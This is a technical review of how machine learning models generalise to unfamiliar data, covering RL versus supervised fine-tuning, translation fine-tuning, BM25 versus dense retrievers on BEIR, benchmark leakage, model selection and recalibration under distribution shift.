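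Part of the RNA gain may come from better-formatted answers rather than better biological predictions. Before reinforcement learning, a program could extract a final answer from only 79% of the smaller model's outputs on the unfamiliar disease; afterwards, it could extract one from all of them. If the unreadable outputs were counted as wrong, the model was already right on 69% of the readable ones (0.547/0.791), which matches its score after reinforcement learning. The reward also included a bonus for the correct format. The model may still have learned something else, because the unreadable outputs may have been on harder questions.

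Reinforcement learning also worked better after supervised imitation training. When Fesser and colleagues trained the smaller DNA model for eight epochs, it scored 0.618 on new pathways with rewards alone, 0.713 with imitation alone, and 0.781 with three epochs of imitation followed by five of rewards. The three runs did not use equal computation, because an epoch of reinforcement learning takes much more than an epoch of imitation.

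Training on biology text helped the smaller DNA model even more on new pathways. Fesser and colleagues trained some models on 200,000 biology web documents before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the task, the smaller DNA model scored 0.935 on new pathways, against 0.724 without the documents, while its accuracy on familiar pathways fell from 0.905 to 0.835. The documents contained none of the benchmark's questions, but Fesser and colleagues did not remove text about the pathways or diseases in the test, so the documents may have covered some of the new pathways.

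### How far do the benefits of rewards reach?

Tianzhe Chu and colleagues made a strong general claim in the title of their 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, which compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). In one task, a model combines the values of four playing cards to make 24. Picture cards all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Models trained with RL coped with the change much better than models trained with SFT, and the same was true in a navigation task. The card test differs only slightly from training, because the game stays the same and only a rule changes.

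Fu and Liu tested a similar degree of shift, using new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model that has seen "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" must translate "jump twice and turn left" into the actions JUMP JUMP LTURN. Across eight tests and two models, adding reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward always improved accuracy over supervised fine-tuning, by 0.3 to 6.6 points.

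The improvement came mostly from choosing better among answers that the model could already produce. On a test with longer action sequences than those in training, the Llama model's first answer was right 11.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 18.6% after reinforcement learning. With ten attempts per question, both versions gave at least one right answer 23.8% of the time. Fu and Liu also found that the supervised models' wrong answers contained more of the three-symbol sequences that were common in training. Those models were reusing familiar fragments, as a model that relies on a shortcut would.

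Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked much further from the training task. They trained two copies of the same model on 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy imitated worked solutions by a stronger model, and the other received rewards for correct final answers. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-7B, in percent:

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After rewards |
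|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |
| SciQ (elementary science) | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

Training by imitation lowered the score on all five tests outside mathematics, including a 47.5-point drop on CommonsenseQA. Training with rewards changed the same scores by between −1.5 and +4.4 points. The large gap between the two methods is therefore due much more to the harm from imitation than to any broad benefit from learning mathematics.

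The smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, seems to be an exception, since training with rewards raised its CommonsenseQA score from 20.1% to 50.5%, but the training probably taught it to use knowledge it already had when answering. The questions have five options, so 20.1% is chance, and a model trained on much of the internet surely has more knowledge of everyday life than it needs to score at chance.

Shi and colleagues also looked inside the models. They used a crosscoder, a tool that describes the internal activity of several models with one shared list of features, each a recurring pattern. For each feature they computed

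(size in trained model) / (size in original model + size in trained model)

A value of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a value near 1 means that almost only the trained model uses it. Imitation produced many features above 0.8 and rewards produced few. This agrees with the test scores, but some of the extra change may come from the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step and was 50 times higher for imitation.

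They then searched for features that cause the wider benefit. They took questions that the original model got wrong and the reward-trained model got right, and found 50 features in the smaller model that were more active on all five tests after training. Switching these features off made the reward-trained model fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the test. Amplifying them in the original model made it succeed on 21% to 38%.

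The choice of questions weakens this evidence. The test used only questions that the reward-trained model had answered correctly and the original model had answered incorrectly, so almost any disturbance would move the scores in the reported directions. Guessing among four options would raise the original model's score to 25%, though some results are well above that, including 56% for Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ. Disturbing the same number of randomly chosen features would be a useful control.

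In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. The models improved on other mathematics tests, from school word problems to competition questions. They barely changed on programming and graduate-level science, and the larger models, most visibly those with 14 billion parameters, got worse on logic puzzles.

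The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Shi and colleagues emphasise that models trained with rewards outperform those trained by imitation, whereas Tan and colleagues include no imitation-trained models and compare each model only with its own earlier scores. The gains outside mathematics in Shi and colleagues' table are also modest when measured against the original Qwen2.5-7B. The studies also used different science tests, one with mostly school questions and the other with graduate ones.

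Results from Shi and colleagues and from Tan and colleagues differ on whether training with rewards on mathematics can damage other abilities. Shi and colleagues' models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and were smaller than the models in which Tan and colleagues saw the clearest harm. The evidence of harm comes from 200 puzzles of one type, which is too narrow a test to show that mathematics training weakens logical reasoning in general.

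### Translation: what a model has to lose

Translation experiments show more clearly how the damage depends on the model's starting ability. Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *EnSiTa*, built a collection of translations between English, Sinhala and Tamil on subjects such as health, news and film subtitles, and added existing Bible and government texts. They fine-tuned several models on one subject at a time, with 1,000 to 25,000 sentence pairs. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 with chrF++, which measures the overlap of short runs of characters and words with a human translation.

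NLLB-600M, a translation model, scored 47.0 on average before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a thousand sentence pairs on the same subject as the test text added 4.6 points, and increasing the data to as many as 25,000 pairs added another 3.9. But when the training set of Bible verses grew from 1,000 to 25,000 pairs, the model's score on FLORES+, a general test set, fell by 7.2 points. The same increase in government text lowered the score by 2.1 points, while more news, subtitles, Wikipedia or general web text raised it by less than a point.

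By contrast, Gemma 3 1B, a small general language model, improved with more data from any subject. Its FLORES+ score was only 8.0 before fine-tuning and rose by between 2.5 and 22.5 points. Ranathunga and colleagues conclude that forgetting affects models that can already translate, while a model that is still learning to translate gains from any parallel text. Gemma's starting score was also so low that it could not have fallen far, even if forgetting had occurred.

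The loss depends on a model's size as well as its ability. TranslateGemma is a version of Gemma that its developers had already trained to translate. After the same light fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter version lost about 3 points on FLORES+, while the 12-billion-parameter version lost none.

For NLLB, the damage grew as the training subject became more distant from the others. Ranathunga and colleagues measured distance by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two collections use each word at the same rate and rises as their word frequencies diverge. Across eight subjects, the rank correlation between a subject's average divergence and the change in the FLORES+ score was −0.71. Film subtitles fit the pattern poorly, because their vocabulary is very different from that of health, government and Wikipedia texts, yet training on more of them did no harm. Subtitles average 7.7 English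 words per sentence and Bible verses 25.2, so the same number of pairs gives the model less than a third as many words, which may explain part of the difference.

A similar pattern appears in further training without example answers. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025), in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, took BERT and continued its pre-training on seven specialised collections, including tweets, film reviews and medical abstracts. For tasks from other subjects, the resulting embeddings were sometimes better and sometimes worse than before. The change tended to be more favourable when the collection covered more of the target's word sequences:

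coverage = (target's distinct word sequences that also occur in the collection) / (all of the target's distinct word sequences)

The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.74, depending on the measure of embedding quality. The collections ranged from 56,000 to 100 million words, and coverage also rises with collection size, so the correlation may partly reflect the benefit of more text.

Fine-tuning does not always improve performance, even on the subject of the training data. An, Jungo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Before Translation*, trained three models on about 19,000 Swiss legal translations. Models trained to imitate the reference translations scored slightly lower than the original models on most measures, while models trained with rewards scored higher on all of them. The reward was chrF, a score for overlap with the reference translation, which had almost no correlation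 (0.05) with a legal expert's ratings of 240 translations. The reward-trained models also scored higher on COMET, a neural measure with a somewhat higher correlation with the expert's ratings (0.24), so they probably learned a little more than how to match the reference wording.

Mixing subjects can make up for a shortage of data. Ranathunga and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 1,000 pairs from each subject and language pair. The mixture helped on subjects with fewer than 5,000 pairs of their own. Where a subject had about 25,000 pairs, a model trained only on them generally did better on that subject, even when the mixture was twice as large.

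## Have larger pre-trained models undone a reversal? The case of text search

Larger pre-trained models have mostly undone the reversal on the standard benchmark. In 2021, neural search models that easily beat an old word-matching formula on familiar data lost to it on many unfamiliar collections. Search models built on large language models now beat the formula on nearly all of those collections, even when trained for search on the same data as the 2021 models. It is less clear how much of the improvement is real transfer to new material and how much comes from earlier training on the benchmark's texts.

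### Matching words and comparing vectors

A search program takes a query and ranks the documents in a collection by how well they seem to answer it. BM25, a formula from the 1990s, adds up a score for each query word t that a document d contains:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f / (f + k₁(1 − b + b × L/L̄))

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here f is the number of times t occurs in the document, L is the document's length and L̄ is the average document length. N is the number of documents in the collection, and n is the number that contain t. The constant k₁ limits how much repetition adds to the score, and b sets the penalty for long documents. Researchers often set k₁ to 0.9 and b to 0.4.

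Suppose a user searches 1,000 documents for "malaria treatment". Ten documents contain "malaria", so that word gets a weight of 4.56, and 200 contain "treatment", which gets 1.61. A document of average length that uses "malaria" twice but not "treatment" scores 4.56 × 2/2.9, or 3.14. Another of the same length that uses "treatment" five times but not "malaria" scores 1.61 × 5/5.9, or 1.36. A document about quinine that contains neither word scores zero, even if it would be useful to the user.

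Dense retrieval can find the document about quinine. A neural network turns every document into an embedding in advance, turns the query into another, and ranks the documents by cosine similarity or a similar measure s(q, d). Developers usually train the network to minimise

loss = −ln [ exp s(q, d⁺) / Σ exp s(q, d) ]

where d⁺ is the right document for the query and the sum runs over d⁺ and a set of wrong ones. Training therefore moves the query's embedding towards the right document and away from the others.

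### Scoring a ranked list

The usual score for the top of the list is nDCG@10. It gives each of the first ten documents credit for its relevance, with less credit further down:

DCG@10 = Σ (2^rel − 1) / log₂(rank + 1)

The label rel is 0 for an irrelevant document and 1 or more for a relevant one. nDCG is the DCG divided by the DCG of the best possible order, and it runs from 0 to 1. If a query has two relevant documents, each with a label of 1, and a program ranks them first and third, its DCG is 1 + 0.5. The best order would give 1 + 0.63, so nDCG is 0.92.

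Recall@1000 is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first 1,000 results. A program that ranks 40 of 50 relevant documents between 11th and 1,000th, and none higher, has a recall@1000 of 0.8 and an nDCG@10 of zero. Researchers also use MRR@10, which averages 1/rank of the first relevant document over all queries, with a query scoring zero if its top ten results contain no relevant document.

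### The reversal of 2021

Many dense retrievers learned from MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with about 530,000 training examples. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021), in *BEIR*, tested ten search programs on MS MARCO and on 18 other collections, most of which the programs had not trained on. These are some of the nDCG@10 scores for BM25 and two dense retrievers trained on MS MARCO:

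| Collection | BM25 | ANCE | TAS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (familiar) | 0.228 | 0.388 | 0.408 |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 0.329 | 0.446 | 0.463 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.665 | 0.507 | 0.643 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 0.465 | 0.306 | 0.383 |
| Touché-2020 (arguments) | 0.367 | 0.240 | 0.162 |
| Average of the 18 other collections | 0.423 | 0.389 | 0.415 |

TAS-B beat BM25 by 18 points on MS MARCO and by 13 on Natural Questions, another set of everyday questions, but trailed it by 8 on BioASQ and by 21 on Touché-2020. Across the 18 collections, BM25 beat ANCE on 14 and TAS-B on 10. A third dense retriever, DPR, was trained on question-answering data that included Natural Questions. It beat BM25 there by 14.5 points and lost to it on all the other collections, so the problem was not limited to models trained on MS MARCO.

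Thakur and colleagues also tested a cross-encoder, a neural network that reads the query and one document together and scores the pair. Reading millions of documents this way for each query would take far too long, so the cross-encoder only reordered BM25's first 100 results. It had trained on MS MARCO too, but it beat BM25 on 16 of the 18 collections, so neural networks as such were not the problem either.

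### Why exact matching held up

One BioASQ question is how loss of the protein HMGB2 affects the clustering of another protein, CTCF. The relevant paper has both names in its title. BM25 can find it without any information about either protein, because it computes each word's weight from the new collection. In a collection of 15 million documents, a name that occurs in 100 documents gets a weight of 11.9, while a word that occurs in a tenth of them gets 2.3.

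A dense retriever compresses each document into a single embedding without access to the query. Training on everyday web questions does little to teach it to distinguish two obscure proteins, so papers about different proteins can end up with similar embeddings. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026), in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, attribute the problem to this combination of new terminology and lost detail. The cross-encoder's success fits their account, since a cross-encoder can compare the words of the query and the document directly.

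Training on the new collection's vocabulary also helps. *On Correlating Factors for Domain Adaptation Performance* (Yüksel and Kamps, 2025) started with a small retriever trained on MS MARCO. It averaged 41.8 on 14 BEIR collections (on a scale of 0 to 100), barely above BM25's 41.1. After further training on artificial queries generated from each collection's own documents, it averaged 46.4. The improvement tended to be larger where the artificial queries shared more vocabulary with the documents.

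Whether this remedy works depends on the training method, however. Tamber, Kazi and colleagues (2025), in *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short*, found that further training on artificial queries with the loss given above often made strong retrievers worse. On SciFact, for example, it lowered one retriever's score from 74.1 to 72.1. Training the same retriever mainly to imitate a cross-encoder's scores raised its score to 76.2 instead.

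Some of the 2021 losses had other causes. TAS-B tended to favour short documents. On TREC-COVID, a collection of papers about the pandemic, TAS-B's top ten results had a median length of 10 words, against 160 for ANCE. About a quarter of the collection's entries are titles without abstracts, and TAS-B ranked many of them highly.

The relevance labels also favoured BM25. Annotators cannot judge every document for every query, so they judge those that existing search programs return, and researchers count the rest as irrelevant. On TREC-COVID, annotators had not judged 6% of BM25's top ten results, 14% of ANCE's and 32% of TAS-B's. Thakur and colleagues judged the missing ones without knowing which program had returned them. BM25's score rose from 0.656 to 0.668 and ANCE's from 0.654 to 0.735, which turned a tie into a lead of almost 7 points for ANCE. TAS-B rose to 0.555 but still trailed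 BM25 by 11 points. On this collection, the reversal was therefore real for TAS-B but an artefact of the labels for ANCE.

### The same training data, a larger model

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of LLMs in Dense Retrieval with Query Likelihood Modeling*, built a retriever from Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it for search only on MS MARCO. They first trained it to write the query from a single vector summarising a partly hidden passage, then trained it with the usual loss. Its nDCG@10 averaged 54.2 on the 14 public BEIR collections, against 42.9 for BM25 and 39.3 for a retriever based on BERT with 110 million parameters. BM25 scored higher only on Touché-2020, with 44.2 against 37.0.

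Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DiffRetriever*, compared several designs with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all given the same MS MARCO training. The designs averaged between 0.565 and 0.671 on seven BEIR collections, compared with 0.472 for BM25. But the weakest design, RepLLaMA, scored below BM25 on SciFact (0.653 against 0.664) and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page (0.503 against 0.567).

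The ranking of large models can also reverse on unfamiliar data. On MS MARCO, RepLLaMA had a slightly higher MRR@10 than DiffEmbed, another of the designs (0.412 against 0.405). On the seven unfamiliar collections, RepLLaMA scored 0.565 and DiffEmbed 0.638.

Wang and colleagues also tested the language models before any training for search. One method prompts the model for a word that represents the text, then compares the model's internal states and likely words for the query with those for the document. Llama 3 averaged 0.503 this way, above BM25, and Qwen2.5 averaged 0.441, below it. DiffEmbed, which averages a model's internal states, scored 0.300 at best. Pre-training alone can therefore beat BM25, but only with some models and some ways of extracting the embedding.

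### Where BM25 still leads

The widest comparison, *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Velev, 2026), tests BM25 and 32 other retrievers under nearly identical conditions. On average across the 14 public BEIR collections, 24 of the 32 scored higher than BM25, TAS-B tied with it, and seven scored lower. Three of those seven (ANCE, coCondenser and SimLM) beat BM25 on MS MARCO, so for them the reversal remains, although Velev was unsure whether the available versions of ANCE and SimLM matched the published ones. The 24 that scored higher include all seven retrievers built from text-generating language models.

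The table shows nDCG@10 except in the first row. RepLLaMA here is a version based on Llama 2, and NV-Embed-v2 is the retriever with the highest BEIR average:

| Collection | BM25 | TAS-B | RepLLaMA | NV-Embed-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (MRR@10) | 0.185 | 0.340 | 0.399 | 0.389 |
| Natural Questions | 0.305 | 0.463 | 0.624 | 0.640 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.595 | 0.481 | 0.846 | 0.839 |
| HotpotQA | 0.633 | 0.584 | 0.686 | 0.833 |
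| SciFact | 0.679 | 0.643 | 0.742 | 0.803 |
| Touché-2020 | 0.442 | 0.162 | 0.269 | 0.362 |
| Average of 14 BEIR collections | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.534 | 0.612 |

BM25 beat all 32 rivals on Touché-2020, a test of finding arguments on controversial questions. The closest were two programs that use a language model to add text to the queries or documents and then run BM25. Thakur and colleagues noted that the relevant documents in this collection tend to be long, so a preference for short documents among BM25's rivals may partly explain the result. The collection has only 49 queries, so BM25's narrow leads are uncertain, but its 17-point lead over RepLLaMA is too large to dismiss.

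KaLM-Embedding, a 2026 retriever with half a billion parameters, trailed BM25 on Touché-2020 and also on TREC-COVID, SCIDOCS (finding the papers that a paper cites) and DBPedia (finding the Wikipedia entry that a query refers to). Its average score was 9 points below the published average, a gap that Velev attributes mostly to the wording of the instruction that accompanies each query.

The strength of the BM25 baseline also varies between studies. On FEVER, a fact-checking collection, BM25 scored 0.753 when Thakur and colleagues indexed titles and text separately, and 0.651 when Velev indexed them together. TAS-B scored 0.700 in both studies, so it falls below BM25 in the first and above it in the second. NV-Embed-v2 scored 0.894 on FEVER, well above both BM25 scores, but differences of this size could determine whether a small model shows a reversal.

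A retriever did not need to be large to beat BM25. GTE, which uses a BERT-style network, averaged 0.587, well above the score of RepLLaMA, which has 7 billion parameters. GTE's developers trained it in several stages on a large amount of data, so broad training for search seems able to make up for a smaller language model.

### The top of the list and the rest of it

A retriever can rank the top results better than BM25 yet find fewer of the relevant documents. TREC-DL 2019 has 43 queries on the MS MARCO passages, with careful human labels. In Velev's results on this set, ANCE beats BM25 on nDCG@10 (0.592 to 0.512) but trails it on recall@1000 (0.647 to 0.741). The strongest models do well on both top ranking and recall, but their order can differ between the two. On MS MARCO, SPLADE-v3, which learns a weight for each word instead of using an embedding, has the best MRR@10 (0.403), while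 NV-Embed-v2 has the best recall@1000 (0.993 against 0.987).

Recall matters when a slower program reorders the first program's results, because it can't recover documents the first program missed. On the unfamiliar collections of 2021, the dense retrievers also trailed BM25 beyond the top ten. BM25 found 71% of the relevant BioASQ documents in its first 100 results, compared with 58% for TAS-B and 46% for ANCE. Velev reports no recall for BEIR, so the newer models' lead there is shown only for the first ten results.

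### Transfer or familiarity?

The obvious explanation for the recovery is that pre-training on much more text taught the newer models vocabulary that the older ones lacked. Results on TREC-COVID seem to support this. GTR-XXL, one of the retrievers Zhang and colleagues list, has 4.8 billion parameters and is based on T5, a language model released in 2019, before COVID-19 was named. It beats BM25 on the BEIR average, 48.6 to 42.9, but trails it on TREC-COVID, 50.1 to 59.5. The retriever based on Llama 2, whose pre-training text extends into the pandemic, scored 84.0 on TREC-COVID.

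The same result would appear if Llama 2 had simply been trained on the TREC-COVID papers. BEIR has been public since 2021, and many of its documents were on the web long before. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) warns that developers pre-train retrievers on nearly the whole public web, so a search benchmark's documents and queries can enter training even if nobody uses its training set. Training on the documents is probably not enough by itself, though. BERT was trained on Wikipedia, yet TAS-B, which is based on a smaller version of BERT, lost to BM25 on HotpotQA, whose documents come from Wikipedia.

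Training on a collection's own queries and answers has a much larger effect. Tamber and colleagues compared two cross-encoders that reordered the same 100 results. RankT5 had trained only on MS MARCO and Natural Questions. The other, based on Google's Gemma model, had also trained on several other collections, including ArguAna (finding counterarguments) and FEVER:

| Collection | RankT5 | Gemma-based | Gain of the Gemma-based model |
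|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (in its training data) | 34.9 | 87.8 | +52.9 |
| FEVER (in its training data) | 84.9 | 93.1 | +8.2 |
| TREC-COVID | 85.7 | 81.8 | −3.9 |
| Touché-2020 | 38.6 | 31.2 | −7.4 |

The Gemma-based model also led on some collections outside its listed training data, so its extra training or its design brought some general benefit. But a BEIR average that included ArguAna would greatly exaggerate that benefit. The strongest general-purpose retrievers learn from broad mixtures of search data, so some BEIR collections may no longer be unfamiliar to them. Retrievers trained for search only on MS MARCO avoid this problem, so their lead of about 11 points over BM25 is better evidence of transfer, although test data may still have leaked into their pre-training.

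Researchers have found direct evidence of such leakage in other kinds of test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public language models that had only been pre-trained. Given a few examples from a question-answering benchmark, some wrote out other complete test questions with their answers. The paper proposes recomputing each score with every leaked item marked wrong. For search, researchers could instead drop the queries that a model can reproduce and check whether its lead over BM25 shrinks.

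If the pre-training text is open, researchers can search it for leaked benchmark text. *IronLLM* (2026) describes a method that searches the training text for five-word runs from a benchmark question, giving more weight to rare runs. Researchers could use it to sort BEIR's queries into those that occur in the training text and those that do not. If familiarity explains the pre-trained models' gains, their lead over BM25 should be larger on the first group. Pre-training the same model twice, once with BEIR's texts and once without them, would be a cleaner test but would take more compute.

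The most practical test is a new collection, either private or written after pre-training ended, with new queries and new relevance judgments. BM25 has no pre-training, so its score would indicate how hard the collection is. If the newer models transfer, their lead over BM25 should be about as large as on BEIR. The annotators would have to judge the top results of every program, or the new labels would repeat the bias of 2021. A smaller lead on recent documents would not prove leakage, because recent documents also contain new terms. A private collection with ordinary vocabulary would help separate these two explanations. None of the comparisons by Zhang, Wang and Velev includes a collection of either kind.

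## How should a model be chosen when future data may differ?

When a developer expects the data to change, scores on several kinds of unfamiliar data are a better guide to choosing a model than its score on familiar data alone, provided the differences between models are larger than chance would explain. Even a small set of labelled examples from the new source is better still. But labels for future data do not exist yet, and researchers disagree about what to use instead.

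### The dispute over selection

Model selection means choosing among candidates that differ in design, training settings or length of training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared three selection rules on seven image collections, each with several domains, such as photographs, sketches and cartoons. They held out one domain as the unfamiliar test and trained on the others, trying 20 random settings for each of nine training methods.

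The first rule keeps the model that does best on held-back examples from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out leaves each training domain out of training in turn and keeps the settings with the best average on the missing domains. The oracle rule uses labelled examples from the test domain itself, which a developer would not have, so it serves only as a reference. These are the accuracies on the unfamiliar domain after ordinary training, in percent:

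| Selection rule | Average of seven collections | Average without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar-data validation | 67.0 | 69.5 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 68.7 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 70.7 |

Familiar-data validation beat leave-one-domain-out validation by 3.2 points, but the difference shrinks to 0.8 points without Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain.

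Results on Colored MNIST also show that validation on familiar data can miss much better models. Invariant risk minimisation, a form of invariance training, scored 51.8% there when the researchers selected models on familiar data, about the same as ordinary training (52.0%). With oracle selection it scored 70.2%, against 58.5% for ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that every selection rule, including selection on familiar data, assumes something untestable about how the new data relate to the old, and that a training method is incomplete until its developers specify a rule.

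Teney and colleagues argue that selecting on familiar data discards the models that do best on unfamiliar data whenever the two scores conflict, as they did on the tissue images. Selecting this way can also hide the conflict. They criticise a study that tuned every method to between 98% and 99% accuracy on familiar data, then reported no correlation with accuracy on unfamiliar data. They recommend tracking several measures, including performance on several distributions.

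Much of the dispute depends on how much of the future data will be unfamiliar. In the first invented example, model A leads model B by 4 points on familiar data and 1 on neighbouring data but trails it by 8 on distant data. If a user expects 80% familiar, 10% neighbouring and 10% distant data, A's expected lead is 3.2 + 0.1 − 0.8 = 2.5 points. With shares of 50%, 20% and 30%, A is expected to trail by 0.2 points. So the familiar-data rule is sensible for a product whose inputs change little, but risky for a program that people will use mainly on new RNA families.

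To estimate A's gain on distant data, a developer needs a stand-in for that data, which can be a poor one. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested models on new combinations of familiar attributes. Validation on familiar combinations usually selected better models than validation on a single held-out combination, but its choices were still 9.26% less accurate on average than the oracle's. Results for held-out domains were more favourable in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026), where choosing checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training) on a held-out domain made the models' confidence match their accuracy better on the target domain.

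An ordinary validation set is even less useful if it contains the same shortcut as the training data. Delzer and Bender (2026) found in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that selection becomes unreliable when few validation images contradict the shortcut. For example, if a shortcut is right for 95% of 1,000 validation items, only 50 items test how a model does when the shortcut fails. An accuracy of 80% on 50 items has a standard error of 5.7 points, so even large differences between candidates could be luck.

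### A procedure for reporting comparisons

The problems described so far suggest a procedure for comparing models:

1. Choose each candidate, including the point at which training stops, before scoring it on the final test items. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that reusing the selection items for the final score can overstate the benefit of choosing a checkpoint. If 20 models were all truly 80% accurate and made independent errors, the best of them would still score about 83% on 500 items.
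2. Test on several unfamiliar sets and report each one, because a model can lead on one and trail on another, as OLMo2 did on language inference.
3. Report scores by band of similarity to the training data, with the number of items in each. Dividing 500 items into five equal bands leaves 100 per band, and an accuracy of 80% then has a standard error of 4 points, so narrow bands need a large test set.
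4. Report precision and recall separately, at a threshold set in advance. F1 hides which kind of error has grown, and a composite such as Qiu's PGscore hides more.
5. Train each candidate from several random seeds and report the spread. BERT models with nearly equal MNLI scores differed widely on HANS, so a comparison of two single runs may mostly compare seeds.
6. Score the candidates on the same items and use a paired test, which looks only at the items on which they differ.

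The first step also applies to choosing when to stop training. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* could not establish that selecting a checkpoint on limited validation data beats keeping the last one.

### How large a difference chance can produce

Suppose two models each answer about 80% of 500 items correctly. The standard error of one score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018

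or 1.8 points. If each model had its own 500 items, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times as large, or 2.5 points. A two-point reversal is then only 0.8 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much in about 43% of such comparisons.

A paired test can do better because it removes the luck of which items are in the test. If b is the number of items only model A gets right, c the number only model B gets right and n the total, then A's lead is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

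√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

A two-point lead on 500 items means that A gets ten more right than B, which can happen in different ways:

| Only A is right | Only B is right | Standard error of the lead | Chance of a gap this large between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 55 | 45 | 2.0 points | 37% |

The same lead is fairly good evidence in the first case and almost none in the second. Models with similar training often make the same errors, so comparing them example by example on the same test data helps most. This helps less when a physics-based RNA program and a deep network fail on different molecules.

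To detect a true two-point lead in 80% of attempts, a researcher needs about 6,300 items per model with separate test sets. With a shared test set, about 3,900 items are enough if exactly one model is right on 20% of them, and about 800 if that share is 4%. A reversal is established only if both the lead on familiar data and the deficit on unfamiliar data pass such a test. Even then, the tests compare only the two trained networks, and retraining them from other seeds could change the result.

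### What reweighting can and cannot repair

A model that does badly on new data may need only a different threshold. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a study of selective predictors, which answer only when their score passes a threshold and leave the other cases to a person. Priye and colleagues set thresholds on labelled calibration data and accepted one only if the data gave strong statistical evidence that precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, was at least 0.90.

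One of their tasks was to sort users' requests by purpose, including out-of-scope requests that fitted none of the available purposes. When the researchers raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%, precision at the old threshold fell to 0.753. Reweighting the calibration data to match the new mixture and choosing a new threshold restored precision to 0.935, but the model then answered only 45.5% of requests.

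As with any label shift, each class's weight is its new share divided by its old share. If 6.25% of the calibration requests are out of scope, as in the study's evaluation pool, the weights are 4.8 for those requests and 0.75 for the rest. Priye and colleagues applied the weights by discarding examples. With these shares, that means keeping every out-of-scope request and about 16% of the others, which leaves about a fifth of the data. A smaller calibration set makes it harder to show that precision is high enough, which probably explains some of the lost coverage.

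These figures assume that the developer knows the new shares. When the researchers estimated the weights with a classifier, coverage was higher, at 0.687, but precision was 0.867, below the target.

Reweighting fails when the right answers change. To simulate this, Priye and colleagues turned some of the model's confident right answers into errors without changing the requests. Every weight was therefore 1, and reweighting had no effect. When they changed 5% of these answers, recalibrating on newly labelled requests raised precision to 0.913, at a coverage of 0.517. When they changed 10%, no threshold met the standard, so the model answered nothing. A monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

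More unlabelled data would not have helped, just as more pictures would not reveal that people had swapped the words "cat" and "dog". According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), guarantees without new labels are possible only under an assumption linking the old data to the new, such as pure label shift.

The number of new labels needed depends mostly on how close the model's true precision is to the target. According to Priye and colleagues, a model with a true precision of 95% needs 179 answered examples for an 80% chance of proving that its precision is at least 90%. Fifty separate guarantees, such as one per type of request, require 450 examples each. If the true precision is 91%, each requires 13,407.

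### Adapting a text detector with a few examples

A few labelled examples can also be used to update the model itself. Shen and colleagues tried this on their RoBERTa detector, which had confidently labelled most human texts from new domains as machine-written. They froze the pre-trained network and trained a small set of added parameters on the nine familiar MAGE domains, so that a few more training steps on any one domain would produce a good detector for it. They then took those steps for the tenth domain, using ten human and ten machine texts.

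They then combined the original detector's probability p₁ with the adapted detector's probability p₂:

p = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂, where w = 2 × |p₁ − 0.5|

The weight w is 1 when the original detector is certain and 0 when its probability is 0.5. These are the shares of machine texts that each detector found while flagging 1% of human texts:

| Domain | Original | Adapted | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
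| News summaries (XSum) | 0.274 | 0.448 | 0.420 |
| Simple explanations (ELI5) | 0.662 | 0.484 | 0.636 |
| Average of ten held-out domains | 0.588 | 0.625 | 0.690 |

The original detector's recall was 0.801 on familiar data. On average, adaptation alone recovered about a sixth of the recall lost on unfamiliar data, and the combination recovered about half. Adaptation alone lowered recall on three of the ten domains. Shen and colleagues state that the combination improved on the original detector in all ten. This is true of AUROC, but the combination lowered recall on ELI5.

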